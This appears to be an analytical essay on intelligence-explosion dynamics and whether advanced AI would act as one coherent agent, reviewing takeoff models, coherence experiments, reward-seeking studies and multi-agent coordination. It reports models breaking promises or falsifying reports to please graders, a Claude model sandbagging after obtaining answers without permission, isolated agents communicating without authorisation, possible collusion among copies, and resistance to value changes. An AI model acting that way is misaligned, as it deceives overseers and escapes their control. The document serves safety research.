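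Research could also speed up because each AI researcher becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale based on many benchmarks. Their reported estimates imply that one extra point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. At 22% per point, ten extra points would be worth as much as running more than seven times as many copies. If this effect dominates, the developer with the best model has a large advantage. That gives some support to the idea that one system will lead, though the ECI does not measure that system's goals.

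### Early estimates and the limits of compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a report with the foundation Open Philanthropy that modelled takeoff as the period between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, a more cautious essay, his median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Only the bottom of that range comes close to a takeoff of days to months. In this model, AI automates a growing share of tasks, which resembles Drexler's services more than a single mind that suddenly starts improving itself.

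In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked the narrower question of what would happen if AI did all AI research but the supply of chips stopped growing. They concluded from past rates of software improvement that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which means λ could be greater than β in the equation.

They considered two obstacles. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of compute. They argued that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. However, developers can't use the same efficiency gain twice. If a training run takes 100 days and software efficiency doubles, they can train an equally capable model in 50 days or spend the full 100 days on a better one.

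*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time needed for each round of improvement is a neglected factor. Growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless that time rapidly approaches zero. In the example where λ is 0.5, the doubling time falls below ten days after 34 doublings. If every round of training and testing took at least ten days and at best doubled efficiency, growth at that point would be extremely fast but could no longer accelerate.

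In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, a program improves itself by rewriting its own code, and one round of improvement might take minutes. Modern AI systems are neural networks that need training, which takes just as long whether one agent or a thousand services designed the network. A unified agent would have an advantage here only if it found a way to improve itself without retraining.

More efficient software may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling software efficiency leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. In this case, software discoveries by AI researchers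 would not raise capability until more hardware was available.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) examined how far an explosion could go using software alone. Their answer depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, how quickly the returns to further research diminish, and how close software is to its ultimate limits. For example, if the limit were about 1,000 times today's efficiency, growth in the λ = 0.5 case would end after ten doublings, when it would be only twice as fast as at the start.

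Unlike Davidson's 2023 report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* leaves out hardware research and increased spending on compute. Cunningham and colleagues include spending in one of their models. In that model, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. This feedback depends on customers, investors and chip factories, so it does not closely resemble one mind improving itself, although one company could receive much of the money.

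### How strong the feedback was in 2026

AI did only part of the work of AI research in 2026, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each improvement in AI added to research effort. They assumed that software efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year, which implies that λ and β are about equal. They found that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. The feedback therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least roughly doubles research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

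The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude, the company's AI model, made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, so this is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers were very likely overestimating the gain, but also that the feedback was getting stronger.

The futurist Ramez Naam considered the feedback weaker still. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

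Small changes in the assumptions can produce either result. In another survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Those numbers give 2% to 4% per point, which would make the feedback about three and a half to seven times too weak, much closer to Naam's estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, not threefold. This would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

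Naam also examined how much extra AI labour achieves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Agent use can also be measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. From OpenAI's data, Naam calculated that token use per researcher had grown to 124 times its earlier level, but the number of experiments per researcher to only 1.6 times, so each doubling of tokens went with only about 7% more experiments.

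These figures don't measure λ directly. Experiments need chips as well as labour, so a chip shortage could limit the number of experiments even if the agents worked well together. But OpenAI also noted that its supply of compute had grown significantly, which would have increased the number of experiments without any help from agents. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of their quality. Researchers might use agents to run better experiments, or waste tokens on work that leads nowhere.

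The data also show that OpenAI was far from handing its research to one agent. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents wrote. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argued that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. In the experiments Naam examined, the gains from extra agents often shrank very quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a similar pattern, in which agents do better than people at AI research tasks on small budgets but worse on large ones, because the benefit of spending more on agents runs out sooner.

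If Naam is right, large numbers of agents working together are less likely to produce a fast takeoff. A low λ slows any takeoff that depends on many AI researchers, including one that a single agent directs, because that agent would also have to run many experiments at once and combine the results. Developers would have to rely on making each model smarter, but this would support the single-agent premise only if one agent could avoid the losses that affect a team, or could improve quickly without much parallel work.

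Naam's evidence may also soon be out of date. Better ways of organising agents could raise λ. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the second essay, noted in its introduction that many people credited a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill listed shortages of data and compute among the things that could stop an acceleration. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

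### Signs of acceleration

In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, but a METR study of Anthropic published two months later found one. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

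Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before it sold shares to the public, and withheld from publication the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR described the 80% figure as very uncertain. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that AI made research faster. Staff and chips were also increasing, so it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without that growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that progress can be rapid even when gains don't compound, and that gains can start to compound before anyone sees progress accelerate.

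The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the feedback to become much stronger soon. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel mainly compares AI research with mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. Much of AI research also has checkable answers, since researchers can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. But it is harder to check whether someone has chosen questions worth years of work, and OpenAI's agents were doing very little of that choosing.

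In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that it matters much who is right and questions whether discussions of AI safety should focus on such an explosion. Smith had written earlier, in an introduction to Naam's first essay, that AI was already superhuman in many ways and would look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an explosion.

The fast-takeoff premise is less important on Smith's view, but speed still matters. If powerful AI arrived more slowly, people would have more time to correct bad goals, but misuse and structural problems would also have longer to develop, since many companies and governments would have powerful AI in the meantime.

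### Does automated AI research produce general ability?

All these models treat faster AI research as a route to AI that is better at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it may not be, because AI systems doing research shut inside a data centre could keep raising benchmark scores without getting much better at anything outside. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

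Tom Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is the actual work of programming, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training an AI on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed points out that there is no equivalent of GitHub, a large public collection of code, for closing an investment deal or winning a knife fight.

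More efficient learning would not help if the data didn't exist. Simulations might not help either, because AI researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether their simulation of it is accurate. Some information doesn't exist until people make choices. For example, nobody can find out what customers will buy without offering them something. Reed also describes preparing for weeks for a twelve-hour board game and seeing the plans fail almost as soon as the other players start to move.

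One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI would learn on the job, as people do. Reed replies that researchers can't design a good general learning method without varied real problems to test it on. This reply is less convincing than the argument about missing data, because many abilities, such as noticing mistakes or planning an experiment, are useful in more than one field, and a method that worked on thousands of different software problems might work elsewhere. Reed acknowledges that training might carry over between fields better than it seems to, but has not seen good evidence of this.

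Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips, but that this will not make models "dramatically different in nature". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In their equations, narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. They consider this more likely in the near term than both accelerating.

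If Reed is right, the classic scenario in which one AI becomes superhuman in private and then outwits everyone is less plausible, because the AI would have had no practice at politics, business or war. General ability would come from using AI throughout the economy, which would take longer and give the organisations that hold useful data some power over developers.

Broad experience could still end up in one system. A company could deploy the same model in thousands of workplaces and train the next version on what it learned there, as makers of self-driving cars already do with their fleets. An AI could also be dangerous without broad experience. Hacking, for example, is a software skill whose results can be checked, and in August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks.

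## Controlled experiments on coherent goals and on groups of agents

The growth equations have no term for an AI's goals, so they can't show whether the systems that speed up research will have coherent ones. Experiments on existing models provide some evidence, but it is mixed. One result suggests that models act less consistently on long tasks, and another suggests that their preferences become more consistent as models get larger.

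### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An AI can fail because it reliably does the wrong thing, or because it does something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much each kind of failure contributes to the mistakes of language models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

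Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

Suppose two models each write a program many times, and the program has to pass four tests. Model A always passes the first three and fails the fourth. Model B fails each test a quarter of the time, at random. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0.

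| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed on average | 25% | 25% |
| Bias² | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Total error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 75% |

Model B's average score on each test is 0.75, which is 0.25 short of perfect, so bias accounts for 0.25², or 0.0625, of its error. The rest is variance. Model A seems to make the same mistake consistently, while model B seems to make mistakes at random.

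Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They scored test results for the software problems as in the example above, and used a similar formula for multiple-choice questions, based on the probability a model gave each answer.

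On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have explained this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were much less consistent with one another.

This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model might reason for longer because it has already started on an unusual line of reasoning. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

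Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy.

Part of the rise on hard questions may come from how the measure works. A model that fails a test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 10% on that test, while a better model that fails it 40% of the time has an error-incoherence of 60%. Because the better model no longer fails nearly every time, a larger share of its error counts as variance. This can't explain the result for reasoning length, because the longer and shorter attempts had similar accuracy.

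Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. This means that, with size, they improved more at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, a fast takeoff could be dangerous even without a unified goal-directed agent.

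### Can a system with inconsistent errors have a consistent goal?

Error-incoherence describes a system's results, so a high figure is only indirect evidence about what the system is trying to do. A chess player can lose in a different way every time and still want to win every game. Consistent errors don't require a goal either, since a map with a misprinted street name sends every driver the wrong way.

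The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training objectives roughly matched them. They acknowledge that the results could differ when developers train for the wrong thing. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Greater capability can shrink the first gap and the variance, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen objective. Suppose a company wants a model to give sound advice but trains it on customer ratings. As the model improves, its random mistakes will disappear, and most of its remaining errors will be bad advice that pleases customers. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

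All of these models date from 2025, and later ones may be better at correcting their own mistakes during long tasks. Developers can also reduce variance by combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging four attempts by model B in the example would reduce its variance from 0.1875 to about 0.047 and its error-incoherence from 75% to 43%.

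An AI acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo actions such as sending an email. But a team of copies could compare proposals before one of them acts. The team would be more consistent than any single copy, but it would keep any bias the copies share. Teamwork could therefore reduce accidents without correcting a wrong goal, and might make the system pursue that goal more steadily.

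### Preferences that become more consistent with size

The coherence theorems are about preferences, which researchers can test more directly by asking models to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They described two outcomes at a time and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

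They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the average utility of *x* is 1 point higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better a single set of utilities predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

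Larger models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. These models also valued gambles at close to the average value of their possible outcomes, as an expected utility maximiser would.

The largest models also seemed to value some outcomes as means to others. They usually preferred situations that were more likely to lead to a good result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

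Some of the preferences resembled those in Omohundro's argument. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. They were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which counts against a general drive for power. Models from different developers became more alike as they grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, AI systems from rival companies may provide less of the variety that Drexler's safeguards require.

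These are still answers to questions, and a bad answer has no consequences for the model. To see whether the preferences affected less restricted choices, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest calculated utility a little over 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities are one of many influences on what models write.

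The format of the questions may also have made preferences look more complete than they were. Someone who has no preference between Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album can't express that by answering "A" or "B". If a model answers "A" half the time, it might be indifferent, or it might have a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's example, could show which of the two it is.

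*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) studied how well language models reflect the values of different cultures. It found that the preferences of leading models often changed with the format of the question. This doesn't refute the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, but preferences that are consistent in one format may not be consistent in another, or in what a model does while working on a task.

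### Why both results can be true

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) averages many answers to estimate a model's overall preferences, which removes much of the variation that *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) measures. A model's individual answers can therefore depart often from its average ranking, even when that ranking is perfectly consistent.

Small departures from a model's preferences add up over a long task. Suppose a model picks the outcome it prefers 84% of the time, as in the calculation above. Asking it repeatedly will reveal its average preference. But if a project involves 20 such choices, made independently, the chance that the model follows its preference every time is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. Different runs of the project will therefore turn out differently, even though the model's average preferences stay the same.

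A long project might also give the model chances to detect and undo its departures. A system that checks its progress against a plan can make many mistakes and still reach the same goal. So the two results together don't rule out coherent long-term behaviour. They suggest that consistent preferences are not enough to produce it, and that developers or the training process must also supply some way of correcting mistakes.

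### What later versions of o3 learned to seek

A model's preferences may also depend on what it predicts will earn a good score. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model could learn to do the task, or it could learn to work out what the grader scores highly and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

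A model can be reward-seeking without reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but decides against it because the grader would probably notice. The model behaves as its designers intended, so it isn't reward hacking, but it is reward-seeking because its behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

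Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a good score will do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't settle which goal it has either, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

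Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, that said, for example, that OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference matters more to the model.

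The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right target, although the version trained to please users sometimes still favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a single training run without safety training. For each version, they trained 36 copies with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told them.

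In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version broke its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late version broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was much more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the grader rewarded results. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

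The rise was smaller on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the evidence there was mixed. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model might think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, at least not to a degree that this method can detect. The amount and variety of training may matter, and so may the model's ability to understand its own situation.

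Other companies' models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that one Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was thinking about graders, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned them.

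These results support two parts of the single-agent premise. The late version of o3 was goal-directed in that it changed its actions when it believed different actions would earn a better score. Its goal was also coherent in one respect, since it favoured the grader's preference on questions as different as punctuation and honesty. But its choices showed no stable ranking of the outcomes themselves, because it favoured honesty under one grader and deception under another.

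The experiments provide less evidence about open-ended goals. A model that aims for a high score on its current task has no obvious reason to influence what happens after the task ends. It could still be dangerous if the easiest way to get a high score were to take control of the grader, or if it sought good scores to protect some other goal. The method can't distinguish a model that pursues the score for its own sake from one that uses the score as a means to something else.

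### How training spreads a strategy

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as a kind of natural selection among a model's attempts at a problem. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in half of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.05 and average success is 0.5, so the equation predicts a rise of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the model will think about the grader in 60% of its attempts after one round and about 69% after two.

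The trait may accompany success without causing it. Perhaps the model thinks about the grader mostly when it is also being careful, and succeeds because of the care. In a simplified simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that traits correlated with success spread even though the reward did not depend on them, but that a trait could not spread if it never appeared.

How fast a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning also depends on how common it is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts a behaviour's later frequency from its frequency before training and how much it raises the reward. In the report's equation, the behaviour's log-odds grow in proportion to *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour. The log-odds therefore grow about 25 times more slowly when 1% of attempts show it than when 50% do. Developers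 who know that a model rarely thinks about its grader may have time to act before this becomes common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general mathematical account of the same process. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments (kinds of training task, each with its own grader).

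A simple calculation shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy helps raises its odds by 1%. If all the rounds are in one environment, a trick that works only there grows as fast as a general strategy, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the rounds are divided equally among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them helps in just 100 rounds, and its odds grow by a factor of about 2.7. The odds of a strategy that works in all of them grow by a factor of about 21,000, so odds that started at 1 to 10,000 would end at about 2 to 1. This leaves out the slow start of rare behaviours, but variety would still favour the general strategy.

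*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different simplified model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over, and this relationship is close to linear on a log-log plot. For large models this is only a hypothesis, and their actual thresholds can't be read off such a plot.

Reward-seeking is also only one of many strategies that are useful across many tasks, as are arithmetic and checking one's work. If such general skills raise the score enough, a model may gain little from also thinking about the grader. Good habits can also spread between fields. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated earlier work by OpenAI by training the open model GPT-OSS-20B to show traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. The model improved in fields outside its training and became harder to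 talk into playing a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried.

Selection therefore favours broad strategies, but which one spreads depends partly on what developers reward. Yudkowsky and Soares base their selection argument on the difficulty of tasks, but variety may matter as much. A long list of easy, bounded tasks might produce a general strategy that no individual task requires.

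### Separate tasks and shared training

Drexler expects a service to stay close to its task because training removes wasted effort. This argument is most convincing if developers train each service separately. If the services are copies of one general model that has learned to seek reward, the copy that writes code and the copy that reviews it will both seek reward.

Whether reward-seeking unites the copies depends on how the grader scores them. Suppose one copy writes a program and another writes tests for it. If the grader rewards the tester for every real fault it finds, the two have opposing interests, and the tester's reward-seeking helps the developers. If the grader instead rewards both copies when the program passes its tests, both gain from easy tests. They could then cooperate against their developers without exchanging a message, because each works out what the grader rewards.

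Shared training can also cause copies to fail at the same time for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose five copies of the late version of o3 each make a promise and independently decide whether to keep it. If they believe the grader rewards honesty, the chance that all five break their promises is 0.09⁵, or about 1 in 170,000. If they believe it rewards finishing the task, the chance is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. A shared belief about the grader can therefore change a group from very safe to very unsafe, even if its members never communicate.

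The shared tendency weakens the claim that separate tasks guarantee separate aims, although it doesn't give the group an open-ended goal. It also gives developers a reason to train critics differently from the systems they criticise.

### When a team does better than one agent

Ngo expected integrated agents to outperform systems made of separate parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this claim by comparing single agents with teams that had the same tools and total token budget. The study covered 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. In some teams, the agents worked independently. In others, they discussed the task with one another, or a central agent assigned the work and checked the results. Hybrid teams combined discussion with a central agent.

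The results depended heavily on the task. Analysing a company's finances is easy to divide, since one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. On tasks like this, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. For example, if a single agent succeeded 35% of the time, such a team would succeed about 63% of the time.

On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. If a single agent succeeded half the time, a team would succeed between 15% and about 30% of the time. With a fixed token budget, agents that send each other messages have fewer tokens left for the problem. A message also leaves out much of what its sender knew, which matters more when the next step depends on all of it.

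Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2, because nobody checked their work before combining it, while central coordination limited this to 4.4. Teams brought little benefit or made results worse once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

That threshold favours integrated agents, because better models will pass it on more and more tasks. But Ngo's prediction concerned systems with different designs, and most of these teams consisted of similar general models. The fixed budget also matters, because a company racing to improve AI might spend a hundred times as much to finish a project sooner, and a team can use the extra money to work in parallel.

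Some AI research, such as testing 50 versions of a training method, divides easily among agents, while working out why the best version fails may not. A developer could give the first job to a team and the second to a single agent. Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, so software could plausibly make this choice automatically. The leading system might then keep changing its structure, so it would be neither a single agent nor a fixed collection of services.

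### Agreement without a leader

A group might come to act like one agent even if nobody coordinates it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which Giordano De Marzo, a computational social scientist, and colleagues tested a very simple version of this. Each agent in a simulated group started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

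Most of the ten models tested still tended to choose the more popular option, and many groups ended in complete agreement. The researchers found that every model followed the same mathematical law, which also describes how atoms in a magnet line up in the same direction. Only one number in the law, which they call the "majority force", differed between models.

In the standard model of a magnet, an agent would choose option A with probability:

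P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(*βm*))

Here *m* is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, *β* is the majority force, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 of 100 agents have chosen A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 2, each agent chooses A with a probability of 69%. Once 69 agents have chosen A, the probability rises to about 82%, and the majority keeps growing. If *β* is 0.5, the probability at 60 agents is only 55%, and the majority shrinks until the group is evenly split. The change from shrinking to growing happens at a *β* of 1.

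Larger groups found it harder to agree. According to Öz, the limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so newer models may have much higher limits.

De Marzo warned that individually aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The agents agreed on an arbitrary option, but they did not plan, divide up work or resist anyone who tried to change the outcome, so the group came to behave as one system without becoming the goal-directed agent that the single-agent premise requires.

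The result matters more for groups of critics. Drexler suggested running each critic as a fixed copy with no memory. These agents also had no memory, but they converged because they could see one another's choices. A company that shows every critic what the others have decided may get one opinion repeated many times. Collecting the opinions separately would prevent this kind of conformity.

### How identical agents could take on different roles

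Agreement doesn't help with jobs that need people to do different things. If two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, one should go and the other should wait. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses a game of this kind to show mathematically how roles could form in a large population of agents. The table gives an agent's payoff.

| | The other agent goes | The other agent waits |
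|---|---|---|
| The agent goes | −1 | 6 |
| The agent waits | 2 | 3 |

Without any way to coordinate, agents who each try to do their best will go at random half the time and earn 2.5 on average. If one always goes while the other waits, and each agent is equally likely to have either role, they earn 4 on average, so having roles raises their average earnings by 1.5 per meeting.

In Puelma Touzel's model, each agent carries a public record that summarises its past actions and slowly fades. When two agents meet, each imperfectly observes how their records differ for that kind of situation. The one that seems to have gone more often goes, and the other waits. Going strengthens its record, so it is more likely to go next time. Small random differences can therefore grow until the population divides into leaders and followers, even though all the agents began alike.

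This happens only if the feedback is strong enough. Puelma Touzel calculates a "loop gain" by multiplying four factors: how long records last, how well agents use the information, how accurately they can read one another's records, and how strongly the group's conventions link records to roles. Differences between agents grow and roles appear if the loop gain is above 1, but the differences fade if it is below 1. Yudkowsky's *k* has a similar threshold, but it describes growth in capability rather than in differences between agents.

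With many kinds of situation, many sets of roles can appear. They may appear almost all at once or one after another, which gives the people running the system time to notice. Puelma Touzel proposes watching how agents' records vary together before the threshold, because that pattern shows which roles will appear first and whether they will appear gradually or almost all at once.

The operator can also stop roles from forming by making the records less effective as a signal. If the loop gain is 1.2, a 20% reduction in effectiveness is enough, because it lowers the gain to 0.96, but the agents then lose the benefits of dividing up the work.

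So far this is a theory supported by simulations, including one with 2,500 simple agents, and nobody has shown that language models follow it. Puelma Touzel presents it as a possible mechanism for the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues described. The model explains how a network of limited agents could organise itself, but not how the network could solve harder problems than its members can. Each agent in the model still pursues its own payoff, so a population can develop an efficient division of labour, perhaps suddenly, without any agent having a goal for the whole population.

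## Agent teams observed in 2026: assigned work and unplanned cooperation

In 2026, developers ran agent teams on projects lasting days or weeks, which provided some evidence of how such groups behave outside experiments and simulations. Three teams produced mathematical proofs that people had asked for. Another group formed without permission when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to test in isolation from one another found a way to communicate.

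### Three proofs by teams of agents

All three proofs were checked with Lean, a computer program that accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

| | Navier–Stokes | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Task | Solve an open problem | Put a known proof into Lean | Put a known proof into Lean |
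| Agents | About 10,000 in the successful group | Dozens | Dozens |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 11 days | 24 days |
| AI system | One internal model, updated during the work | One internal model | AxiomProver, a multi-agent system |

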